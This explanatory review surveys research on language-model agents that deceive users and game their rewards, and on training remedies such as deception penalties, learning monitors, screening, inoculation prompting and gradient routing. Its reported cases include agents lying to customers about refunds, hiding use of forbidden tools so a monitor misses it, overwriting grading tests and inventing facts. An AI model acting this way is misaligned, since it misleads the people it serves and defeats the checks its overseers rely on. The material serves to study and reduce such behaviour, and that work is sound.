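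## Language-model agents that deceive people: a deception penalty compared with a redesigned evaluation

In the text adventures, annotators had already labelled every scene, so the experimenters could train a model to recognise deceptive actions. Ordinary conversations have no such labels. A language model writes new sentences each time, and it can mislead people with true statements. Designers need a way to measure deception in conversation before they can penalise it.

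### Measuring what the listener believes

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one task, a language model plays the seller of a house and another plays a buyer deciding whether to visit. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. Only the seller's instructions contain these five facts. As the conversation goes on, a third model estimates how strongly the buyer believes each statement about the house.

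From these estimates, Abdulhai and colleagues calculate what they call belief misalignment:

misalignment = (Dₙ − D₀) / n

D₀ is the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth before the seller speaks, and Dₙ is the distance after the seller's n messages. Each distance is the sum of the gaps between belief and truth for the five facts. A positive result means the conversation left the buyer further from the truth.

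In an invented example, the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of five statements, so the total distance from the truth is 2.5. The seller falsely says that the house is big, and the buyer's belief in that statement rises to 0.9 when it should be 0. The distance is now 2.9, so the misalignment is 0.4. But if the same message also truthfully mentions a garage, the buyer's belief in the garage rises to 0.9 as well and the distance returns to 2.5. The misalignment is then zero even though the buyer believed the lie, because the true statement about the garage cancelled it out.

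Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with four other measures. Three come from a judge model, which counts the seller's deceptive messages, counts the false ones, and rates each message for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. The fourth, deceptive regret, is how much the buyer's beliefs change, whether towards the truth or away from it. Twenty people rated 60 conversations from four tasks. Belief misalignment matched their ratings best, with a correlation of 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74 and the judge's three measures at 0.58 to 0.67. Sixty conversations are too few to establish that belief misalignment matches people's ratings better than deceptive regret does.

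The measure also showed mixed effects from instruction tuning, the usual training that makes a model follow requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-70B's score as a house seller rose from 0.20 before instruction tuning to 0.67 after it. Its score as a nutritionist advising a patient fell from 0.52 to 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that this training discourages misinformation where accuracy helps with the task, but makes models more deceptive where deception helps.

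### The penalty in the house-selling task

One proposed reward for reducing deception combines a task score with a penalty for belief misalignment. The model receives both at the end of the conversation, so training can link a false belief to hints the seller gave several messages earlier.

Some versions of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the task score, some on the penalty and one on both. The version that deceived least was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its label in the results lists only the penalty. The version trained on both used KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

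| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, deception penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, task reward and penalty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, deception penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

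The PPO version showed 77.6 per cent less deception than the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which is the paper's headline figure, and 74 per cent less than the model before training. Task reward was about a quarter lower in both comparisons, a drop that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as no significant sacrifice. The standard deviations are large, at 0.2 or more, but they measure variation between individual conversations. An average over many conversations is much more precise, so the drop is probably real.

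The penalty may not have caused the decline, however. The version trained only on task reward also ended at 0.40, so something about the training seems to have made these models worse at selling. Comparing the KTO versions with each other gives the fairest estimate of how much the penalty lowers task reward. Replacing the task reward with the penalty reduced misalignment from 0.44 to 0.28 and task reward from 0.40 to 0.39. Supervised training on filtered conversations kept task reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

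Task reward is also an awkward measure of performance here, because it counts a visit as a success even when the buyer came because the seller invented a backyard. An honest seller can therefore be expected to lose some visits that buyers would not have wanted to make if they had known the truth. A better measure would count only visits by buyers whom the house suits.

Prompting models to be truthful was less reliable than training. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama had a misalignment score of 0.75 with such a prompt, no better than its 0.67 without one. The prompt did seem to help Gemma-2-27B, which scored 0.33 with it and 0.48 without.

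The penalty works only because its designers wrote down the five facts and knew the right answer to each. Someone would have to do the same for every subject on which an agent might mislead a customer. The 77.6 per cent figure also comes from the measure the model was trained on, so part of it may reflect responses that satisfy the measure but would still mislead a human buyer, such as those that offset a lie with irrelevant truths.

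### Checking that the agent knew the truth

Belief misalignment is the same whether the seller lies or makes a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) distinguishes lies from mistakes with KnownLieBench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Each of its 112 cases is based on a written rule from a legal source or a retailer's published policy. In 64 cases, the rule entitles the customer to what they want, such as a refund to their card. In the other 48 it does not, so an agent can honestly refuse.

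Before the conversation starts, the model receives the rule, the customer's record and the customer's request. It then answers a neutral question about whether this customer is entitled to the refund. No customer is present, and the model has no reason to refuse. If it answers wrongly, the case does not count towards its deception rate.

The model then plays the agent. In the refund cases, it gets a private note saying that cash refunds will count against its performance and that it should avoid them "by any means available". The note doesn't mention lying, but that phrase comes close to permitting it. A judge model, GPT-5.1, records a lie only if it can quote the false claim, and a program checks that the agent wrote those words. The judge agreed with human labels about 93 per cent of the time.

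Across 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of the eligible conversations. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Without the private note, the rate was at most 2.1 per cent for the 16 models with published figures, so the lies under pressure are unlikely to be ordinary errors.

The neutral question covers only what the customer is entitled to. An agent may also invent a fee or a deadline, and the check cannot establish whether it knew these were false. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent at some point mentioned the option the customer was owed, so the lie may have been about something else.

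### Training for and against the customer

The experimenters used the same cases to train Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in 51 per cent of eligible conversations under the private note. They tried two kinds of reward. The first, an outcome reward, depended only on the agent's final action in the company's computer system. Its honesty-directed version favoured giving customers what they were owed, and its company-directed version favoured the outcome the company preferred. The second kind depended on the judge's label, with one version rewarding the agent for not lying and the other for lying.

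They also varied the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the best-scoring of several attempts. Preference training, here with DPO, trains it to favour better attempts over worse ones. Online reinforcement learning scores new attempts as the model produces them. The table gives deception rates in per cent.

| Reward | Method | Before training | Honesty-directed | Company-directed |
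|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Supervised | 51 | 40 | 52 |
| Outcome | Preference | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| Lie label | Supervised | 47 | 45 | 52 |
| Lie label | Preference | 47 | 46 | 55 |
| Outcome | Online | 51 | 49 | 53 |

Only one of the ten results differs clearly from its baseline: honesty-directed supervised training on the outcome reward lowered deception by 11 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3 to 18. The intervals for the other nine all include zero. The two baselines come from the same untrained model, which lied in 51 per cent of cases in one round of tests and 47 per cent in another, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of an effect. With only two training runs per setting, even the 11-point fall could be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

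Weak training probably explains some of the null results. Online training lasted only 50 steps, and its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was a hundredth of the rate in supervised training. The experimenters did not tune these settings and caution that others might have had more effect.

The company-directed outcome reward also provided few successful examples for supervised training. The untrained model reached the company's preferred outcome in 10 per cent of its attempts and the outcome the customer was owed in 49 per cent, so there were far more honest successes to train on.

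Neither explanation accounts for the weak result from the honesty-directed lie label. That label had the most examples, since 70 per cent of the attempts contained no lie, and it used the same supervised method that worked with the outcome reward, yet deception fell by only 2 points. This may be because an agent can avoid lying and still withhold the refund, which leaves it under the same pressure in the next conversation, whereas an agent that learns to issue the refund has nothing to lie about. In one matched example, the untrained model invented a store-credit rule to avoid refunding a customer's card. After training on the outcome reward, it refunded the card.

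Training on the lie label did change how often the model's lies succeeded. In most of these cases, a lie counts as successful if the customer fails to notice it and does not get what they were owed. In conversations without the private note, the success rate rose from 41 per cent to 77 per cent after company-directed supervised training, and to 76 per cent after honesty-directed training. These figures are imprecise because they cover only conversations with a lie, but both increases are too large to dismiss as chance. Because the rate rose after both kinds of training, the experimenters attribute the increase to the conversations the model imitated, not to the goal of the reward. A developer who measured only how often the model lied would have missed this increase.

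The study did not separately score how well the agent did its job, so its results don't show how much performance was lost, if any, with the 11-point reduction. The model's accuracy on neutral questions stayed between 67 and 73 per cent, which suggests that it had not forgotten the rules. The company would pay out more refunds, but it already owed them.

### Why an evaluator with a partial view rewards deception

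The outcome reward worked without anyone having to detect lies because it depended only on what the agent did. Li and colleagues, who studied agents that learned to look up answers with a forbidden tool, also trace deception to a gap between the agent's actions and the evidence used to evaluate it.

A reward can depend only on what the evaluator observes, so two attempts that look the same to the evaluator earn the same reward, even if the agent behaved differently. In the question-answering task, honest searching sometimes fails while the forbidden tool gives the answer directly, so using it earns more reward on average, even if nobody prefers cheating.

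*When Your AIs Deceive You* proved a general version of this point. If a policy has the highest observed return but not the highest true return, it must benefit more from evaluation error than the truly best policy does, by at least the difference in their true returns. The invented repair assistant is an example, since its deception gains more from the user's mistaken rating than it loses in true return.

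Li and colleagues add two other settings to the question-answering task. In the shopping task, the agent must buy an item that matches a customer's request from an online shop with more than a million products. Two forbidden tools make this much easier, and the reward depends only on the purchase. In the role-playing task, the agent has a private work log that describes something it did wrong, and the person affected asks for an explanation. For example, a software engineer has deliberately left backdoors in a client's code, and the client asks why hackers broke into the website just after the engineer supposedly secured it.

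The paper's figures only partly support its claim that training for task success raised deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three settings. The claim holds for question answering, where the agents came to use the forbidden tool almost every time. In the shop, the trained agents made about one forbidden call per purchase and almost never succeeded without one, but the untrained models had made such calls even more often. In role-playing, deception rose from 88 to 93 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, but fell from 81 to 77 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 69 to 31 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

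The role-playing setting also fits the explanation less well. Its reward comes from a reward model that receives the whole record, including the work log and the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that the model's information is still partial in effect, because it cannot tell a full confession from a convincing excuse. That is a different failure, and giving the model more information would not fix it. No human raters took part in training in any of the three settings.

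### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Their remedy keeps the original reward and adds a penalty based on the full record of the agent's actions. It is therefore a combination of a penalty and a redesigned evaluation. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt earns a task reward for its visible result.
2. A second model, the monitor, reads the complete record of each attempt. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation with three parts: a quotation of what the agent did, one or more quotations as evidence, and a sentence explaining why this was dishonest.
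3. A program checks that every quotation appears in the record. A third model, the verifier, then judges whether the quotations support the explanation, and gives a score from −1 for a baseless accusation to 1 for a clear one.
4. The monitor trains on these scores while the agent stays fixed.
5. The updated monitor inspects the same attempts again. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the score of any supported accusation, and the agent updates once on the result.

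A baseless accusation lowers the monitor's reward but does not raise the agent's. Where task rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is above 1, the penalty for a clear, detected deception always exceeds the reward it can bring. Role-playing scores have no upper limit, so λ is adjusted automatically during training, like the multiplier in the constrained methods.

The monitor learns faster than the agent, so the agent always faces a monitor that has just trained on its latest tricks.

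The verifier never changes, so the method depends on its accuracy. In the theory, the monitor receives a reward of c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no problem, and −c for anything else, so a right answer scores at least c more than a wrong one. If the verifier's average score is never off by more than c/2, its errors can't rank a wrong answer above the right one, and the monitor still does best by telling the truth. The penalty must also stay larger than the gain from deception.

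Removing parts of the verifier made it too inaccurate to keep the agent from using the forbidden tool. Without the check on quotations, it approved about half of the monitor's false claims, and the agent went back to using the tool in 99.9 per cent of cases. Because the monitor could invent evidence instead of finding it, its accusations no longer showed the agent which behaviour to avoid. When the verifier had to score accusations without reasoning first, it rejected 87 per cent of the valid ones, and forbidden use again reached nearly 100 per cent. The complete verifier had an estimated error of between 0.18c and 0.49c, depending on the model, with the largest figure only just inside the limit.

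### Results against five baselines

Li and colleagues compared their method with five others. The first trains on task reward alone. Mixed safety training adds general examples of helpful and safe behaviour, which make up about half of each batch. A verdict monitor is a fixed model that judges whether each attempt is deceptive and penalises the agent accordingly. In self-monitoring, the agent learns to assess its own reasoning and then receives a penalty based on that assessment. A frozen critique monitor uses the same accusations and verifier as the full method, but never learns.

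The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent. Honest success means a correct answer, or a fully successful purchase, without using a forbidden tool. All figures except the reward-model score are percentages.

| Training | Role-playing: reward-model score | Role-playing: deception | Questions: forbidden tool use | Questions: honest success | Shop: honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
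| None | −4.31 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Task reward alone | 3.16 | 30.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed safety training | 3.48 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Verdict monitor | 0.66 | 80.1 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 76.6 |
| Self-monitoring | −2.44 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Frozen critique monitor | 1.05 | 96.6 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 80.5 |
| Learning monitor | 2.41 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 85.9 |

With the learning monitor, forbidden tool use fell to zero in question answering for all three agents, and deception in role-playing fell to between 6 and 9 per cent. The agents had learned to cheat in question answering and shopping before the monitor's training began, so the method removed existing behaviour in those tasks.

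Honest success rose at the same time. The two smaller agents answered 38 and 47 per cent of questions honestly, up from 16 and 28 per cent before any training, and made 67 and 80 per cent of purchases honestly, up from none. Li and colleagues report that the method can match ordinary training in environments without shortcuts. That is the right comparison for measuring the performance lost to honesty, and by that standard the loss was small. The honest agents must have scored much lower on the original reward, since the forbidden tool supplies correct answers and honest searching found fewer than half of them.

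Fixed monitors sometimes increased deception. With the frozen critique monitor, Qwen3-8B's deception in role-playing rose to 97 per cent, three times the rate after training on task reward alone. In question answering, Qwen3-4B still used the forbidden tool 97 per cent of the time, and the share of cases in which it also hid this from the user rose from 7 to 49 per cent. It had learned to avoid the penalty by hiding its use of the tool instead of stopping. In role-playing, agents under weaker oversight invented innocent motives, blamed unrelated causes, or admitted a malicious act but called it an accident.

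The honest agents had lower role-playing scores. The reward model gave them −0.15, −0.90 and 2.41, compared with 1.80, 2.38 and 3.16 for agents trained on task reward alone. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the agents' confessions. In the backdoor example, the honest agent admits that it planted the backdoors on purpose and offers to pay for repairs. A reward model that scores this below a smooth excuse is a poor guide to what the client would want, so much of the drop may not mean that the answers were worse. But the study has no other measure of the quality of these answers, and some of the drop might reflect less helpful explanations.

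The gap was smaller for the largest agent, and smaller still with a weaker monitor. When a 3-billion-parameter model monitored Qwen3-8B, the agent deceived in 5.6 per cent of cases and scored 2.97, which was 0.19 below the agent trained on task reward alone.

Misconduct is also easier for a monitor to detect in these settings than in most real ones. The work log contains a plain description of the agent's misdeed, and the rules in the other two tasks explicitly forbid certain tools. A short program could have penalised every forbidden call. Li and colleagues withheld that information from the training to test whether the monitor could find the problem by itself. It did, but it always had a written record of the misconduct to quote.

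### What each method has to detect

The three studies measure different kinds of behaviour. The next table applies their measures to the invented repair assistant. The definition of deception in the two-player games requires an intent to create a false belief, and none of these measures tests whether the assistant had that intent.

| What the assistant does | Does the belief penalty apply? | Is it a lie under the knowledge check? | Can the record monitor object? |
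|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the repair failed but reports success | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the record shows the failure |
| Wrongly thinks the repair worked and reports success | Yes | No | Only if the record shows the failure |
| Uses a forbidden shortcut and hides it, but the repair works | Only if the shortcut is on the list of facts | Only if it makes a false claim | Yes |
| Misleads the user with true statements | Yes | No | Yes, if it can explain how |

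To compute the belief penalty, designers need to know the truth about every listed fact and have a good estimate of what the user believes. The penalty also applies to honest mistakes, which may be useful if designers want the assistant to check its work before reporting. But it gives the assistant a reason to say as little as possible about anything uncertain, because silence doesn't change the user's beliefs.

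The record monitor can detect deception without the right answer to the user's question if the log is complete and contains a contradiction, such as a restricted tool call followed by a claim that the answer came from an ordinary search. If the assistant claims that tests passed but never ran them, the log exposes the lie. If it ran them and misunderstood the result, the monitor has to interpret the result better than the assistant did. If part of the assistant's work happens outside the log, the monitor is in the same position as the original evaluator.

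The methods also appear to affect performance in opposite directions, with task reward falling in the house-selling task and honest success rising in question answering. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers measured success. Abdulhai and colleagues count a visit as a success even if a lie persuaded the buyer, so making the agent honest can only remove successes it gained by lying. Li and colleagues exclude answers from the forbidden tool, so the cheating agent scores zero and an honest one has plenty of room to improve on that. Their method would also have seemed to reduce performance if they had counted every correct answer. The penalty might have seemed to have no effect on performance if Abdulhai and colleagues had counted only visits by well-informed buyers.

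## A coding task with a loophole: penalising, screening out or isolating the cheating

How much performance an honest agent loses depends on what counts as success, which people can dispute when the task is a conversation. Success is easier to judge in programming, because a program either passes a full set of tests or fails. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, uses such tests to compare ways of training a model on a coding task where it can cheat.

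### The task and its loophole

The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model answered without reasoning step by step first. An answer earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. Each run lasted 200 training steps, with three random seeds per setting.

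The loophole is a mistake a real developer could make. The grading software runs the tests by calling a function named in the prompt. If the model's answer defines a function with the same name, the new function replaces the real one, so a test that checks nothing earns full marks. The prompt does not mention this possibility.

An answer counts as cheating if it passes the model's own test but fails the real ones. This is reward hacking, though it may not always be deception. The model often wrote comments that misdescribed its code, but the experimenters could not tell whether the comments reflected an intent to mislead or a misunderstanding.

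Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 per cent of answers. It usually found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated on about 79 per cent of new problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem but replaced the test anyway. A second baseline model, trained the same way but with the loophole closed, cheated in about 0 per cent of answers. A model trained with a good remedy should cheat as rarely as this second baseline and solve at least as many problems. The experimenters counted solved problems with the loophole closed, so cheating could not raise the score.

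### How a penalty changes an update

The experimenters used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and training compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

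In a hypothetical group of answers, two are correct, four cheat and ten are wrong. The penalty for cheating is 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests, and the monitor makes no mistakes. The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer.

| Answer | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | 1.29 | 2.65 | 2.24 |
| Cheating (4) | 1.29 | −0.38 | Left out |
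| Wrong (10) | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.45 |

Without intervention, training reinforces cheating as strongly as correct work. The penalty reduces the reward for cheating to 0.5, so training discourages cheating as it does any wrong answer. The penalty also doubles the advantage of correct answers, because fewer answers now earn a high reward. Screening has a similar effect on correct answers but does not directly discourage cheating. Screening makes wrong answers less likely, and some of the probability they lose may go to cheating.

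### Results with a perfect monitor

With a monitor that used the true test results, the cheating rate was about 0 per cent with the penalty and 0.9 per cent with screening. The experimenters had expected screening to remove cheating completely. They attribute the remaining 0.9 per cent to answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test. These did not count as cheating, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Replacing the test therefore became more common, and some of the answers that did so were wrong.

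Both models also solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole. The experimenters suggest two possible explanations but tested neither. Training may reinforce some similar behaviour that they failed to notice, even with the loophole closed, or cheating may be associated with poor reasoning, so that discouraging it improves the rest of the model's work.

The result could also be due to chance. The statistical test compared average scores on each problem after combining the three seeds, so it accounts for differences between problems but not for differences between training runs, which were large throughout the study.

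### Monitors that make mistakes

To find out how accurate a monitor needs to be, the experimenters randomly flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels, lowering its accuracy to 90 or 70 per cent. With the 90 per cent monitor, the cheating rate under the penalty averaged 15 per cent, and one of the three runs learned to cheat. At both levels of accuracy, the penalty prevented more cheating than screening did but also reduced learning more.

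They also tested two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe was only 80 per cent accurate during training, but with the penalty, the cheating rate stayed at 0 per cent in all three runs, a better result than with the simulated monitor that was 90 per cent accurate. The probe may have detected early signs of cheating, though they did not establish this. When they used the probe for screening, the model cheated in one of the three runs.

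The other monitor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged each answer. Its accuracy fell from 67 per cent before training to about 50 per cent during it, mainly because it flagged honest answers. It still caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the cheating. The penalty still gave some protection against cheating, but with screening, the model being trained cheated in two of the three runs. With both methods, it learned much less about programming than it did with the probe or the perfect monitor.

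False alarms reduce learning because GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer. If the monitor wrongly penalises a correct program, training discourages all of its code, including the parts that solved the problem. With screening, a false alarm only means the answer goes unused. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than those trained with penalties (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 4.3). This difference is substantial, given that the untrained model solved only about 12 per cent of the test problems.

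However, screening was less reliable at preventing cheating. With five monitors and three seeds, each method had 15 runs. Cheating rose above 20 per cent in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. Most runs ended with cheating either near zero or between 40 and 60 per cent, so an average over three seeds is a poor predictor of a single run.

A penalty can be too small even when the monitor is accurate, as in the penalty run that failed. The monitor caught 90 per cent of the cheating, but cheating still earned an average reward of 0.8, more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have taken away more reward for each false alarm.

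Screening can fail by removing too many answers. In one run, the monitor discarded more than half the answers, leaving a small batch with very few correct programs. The few cheating answers it missed then strongly influenced each update, and cheating spread within a few steps. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

### More seeds and easier problems

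A 2026 workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, concluded that the best remedies performed about as well as training without the loophole. But in a longer study later that year, Wong and colleagues trained with ten seeds for 400 steps, and most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still learned to cheat. Models trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model. Those trained with the judge penalty solved slightly more, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

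The probe's training data may explain much of the difference from 2025. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this cheat, while the basic probe in 2026 was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, it again suppressed the cheating. The successful probe therefore depends on knowledge that developers will often lack, and those who have such examples could fix the loophole itself.

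The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The simulated monitors' mistakes were random, so training could not exploit a pattern in them. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of problems, while those trained with the weaker Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 per cent.

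Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but could damage the model. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, the model ended up producing only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs.

Easier training problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every run learned to cheat when the untrained model could solve 20 per cent of the problems, but only 60 per cent of runs did when it could solve 49 per cent, and they began about 70 steps later. This may be because, under GRPO, a cheat has a smaller advantage when more of the other answers in its group are correct. If a share f of a group earns the higher of two rewards, each of those answers has an advantage of √[(1 − f)/f]. A lone cheat among 15 wrong answers therefore has an advantage of 3.9, which falls to 0.9 if eight of those 15 answers are correct instead.

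*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found a similar effect in two other small models that could also rewrite their tests. At first both models rewrote the tests badly and earned little, so they went back to solving problems. When they solved too few, they returned to cheating, this time successfully. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B did, because it still solved fewer of them. Limiting the number of correct answers that could influence each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

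Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a lower flagging threshold, and either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In the medical chatbot task, the stronger judge lowered the rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions by 23.2 points, to the level of a model trained without that incentive, and performance did not fall. Screening with the probe lowered the rate by 22.4 points, and performance fell by 1.2.

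In a third task, the model earned reward for writing detailed, accurate and readable biographies, and it learned to invent facts. The improved judge stopped the fabrication completely. The probe reduced it by only 9 points, because it detected only about 30 per cent of the invented facts during training. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method completely prevented reward hacking without affecting performance.

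### Why the reward record is not enough

All these methods need a monitor with information that the original tests lack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable. The proof covers training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 0.35 to 0.30. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

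p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Wrong answers have more influence on each update when they are common, which tends to make them more common still. In one simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 per cent were wrong, and fell throughout when 50 per cent were wrong.

The impossibility proof relies on exchanging labels. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and the other wrong. If the labels were swapped, the verifier would still accept both kinds, so the training record would be the same, however much data it contained. Any rule based only on that record must therefore make the same correction in both cases. If the correction reduces wrong answers in one case, it reduces correct answers in the other.

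Checking some accepted answers does help. Moya and colleagues use these checks to push training away from wrong answers, and remove any part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows. Every reduction in accepted wrong answers is then matched by an equal increase in accepted correct ones.

They tested this on a small language model that had to rewrite a string of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 per cent. This is encouraging for developers who can run a few reliable checks. But the proof that the correction works depends on the audits covering every kind of wrong answer the model produces, and a random sample might miss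 a rare kind.

### Asking for the cheating during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the cheating, then remove it when they use the model. They hope the model learns to cheat when asked rather than in general. This method does not require a monitor during training.

In *Steering RL Training*, this gave incomplete protection. Once the instruction was removed, the model cheated little in some runs, but in others it had learned the behaviour almost fully. The most protective instruction described the loophole and said that the model's only aim was to pass the tests, but it also reduced programming performance the most. Describing the loophole also defeats part of the purpose, because developers can only describe cheating they already know about.

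Inoculation prompting had worked earlier when models were trained to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, however, the instruction also affects which answers the model tries. If nearly all of them cheat, the model gets little practice at solving the problems. This could explain the lower performance, and a later experiment with an arithmetic task supports the idea. Inoculation prompting performed as well as the best alternative when cheating was possible on only half of the prompts, but did worse when it was possible on all of them.

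### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced that alternative, a method called GRAFT. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and lets the model learn to cheat, but tries to confine the cheating to parameters that developers can delete.

Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two together add about 0.7 per cent. Training then works as follows:

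1. The model answers with both adapters switched on, and each answer earns its usual reward.
2. If the monitor does not flag an answer, training updates both adapters.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. On a separate set of "anchor" problems, the forget adapter is off and training updates only the retain adapter, so that it learns to work alone.
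5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

This is possible because, once GRPO has calculated the advantages, the update is a sum of each answer's separate contribution. Doubling the update for flagged answers makes up for the adapter that does not learn from them. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating less than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would indirectly affect the reward.

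Ward and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, using a monitor that recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When penalised, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another on about 26 per cent of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38 per cent of answers before the experimenters deleted one of its two adapters. Afterwards, it cheated on 1.6 per cent of answers, compared with 4.7 per cent before this training. It also solved more puzzles than the starting model, by roughly 16 percentage points according to the paper's text and 19 according to a table (from 60.2 to 79.2 per cent). When the experimenters updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, cheating stayed at about 22 per cent, so the benefit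 came from the routing.

They also compared GRAFT with penalties and screening in six simple tasks, using a model with 135 million parameters. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and received extra reward for adding words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". Across the six tasks, models trained with penalties or screening still cheated often, almost always in forms that the monitor could not detect. GRAFT reduced both the detectable and the undetectable forms more than any other method did.

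Isolating the cheating can reduce cheating that the monitor misses in several ways. If the model already earns a high reward from a detectable cheat, it gains little by finding another, which seems to be what happened in the arithmetic puzzles. The forget adapter may also make undetected cheating so likely that training makes little change to the retain adapter. Or the forget adapter may contain features common to many kinds of cheating and absorb most of each update. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for the last two explanations.

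A further experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate records of coding work, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating records were labelled. When later told to cheat, the model never did, while a model trained on records with all the cheating removed cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. The two models solved about the same number of tasks honestly. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced little cheating and the comparison was inconclusive. The experiment also used supervised imitation with one seed per method, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

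GRAFT often led to lower task performance than penalties did in the simple tasks. It leaves the incentive to cheat in place, and a model that always cheats produces no correct answers to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Without anchor problems, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks, although leaving them out made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles.

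GRAFT's success also depends on whether the cheating the monitor detects is similar enough to the cheating it misses. In an addition task, swapping which words the monitor detected left the cheating rate under GRAFT at about 60 per cent. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so their results do not show how often developers would need GRAFT.

### Scoring answers by the model's internal state

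In April 2026, Wu and Tang proposed a method that needs no examples of the particular cheat. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters. In each pair, one sentence expressed a wish to take a shortcut and the other a wish to do the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut direction". They can then score an answer by how far its activations point in that direction.

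The score distinguished cheating programs from honest ones well, although none of the sentences were about programming. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were much less useful. The model's cheating resembled taking a shortcut more than deceiving someone, though these results do not prove that it had no intent to deceive.

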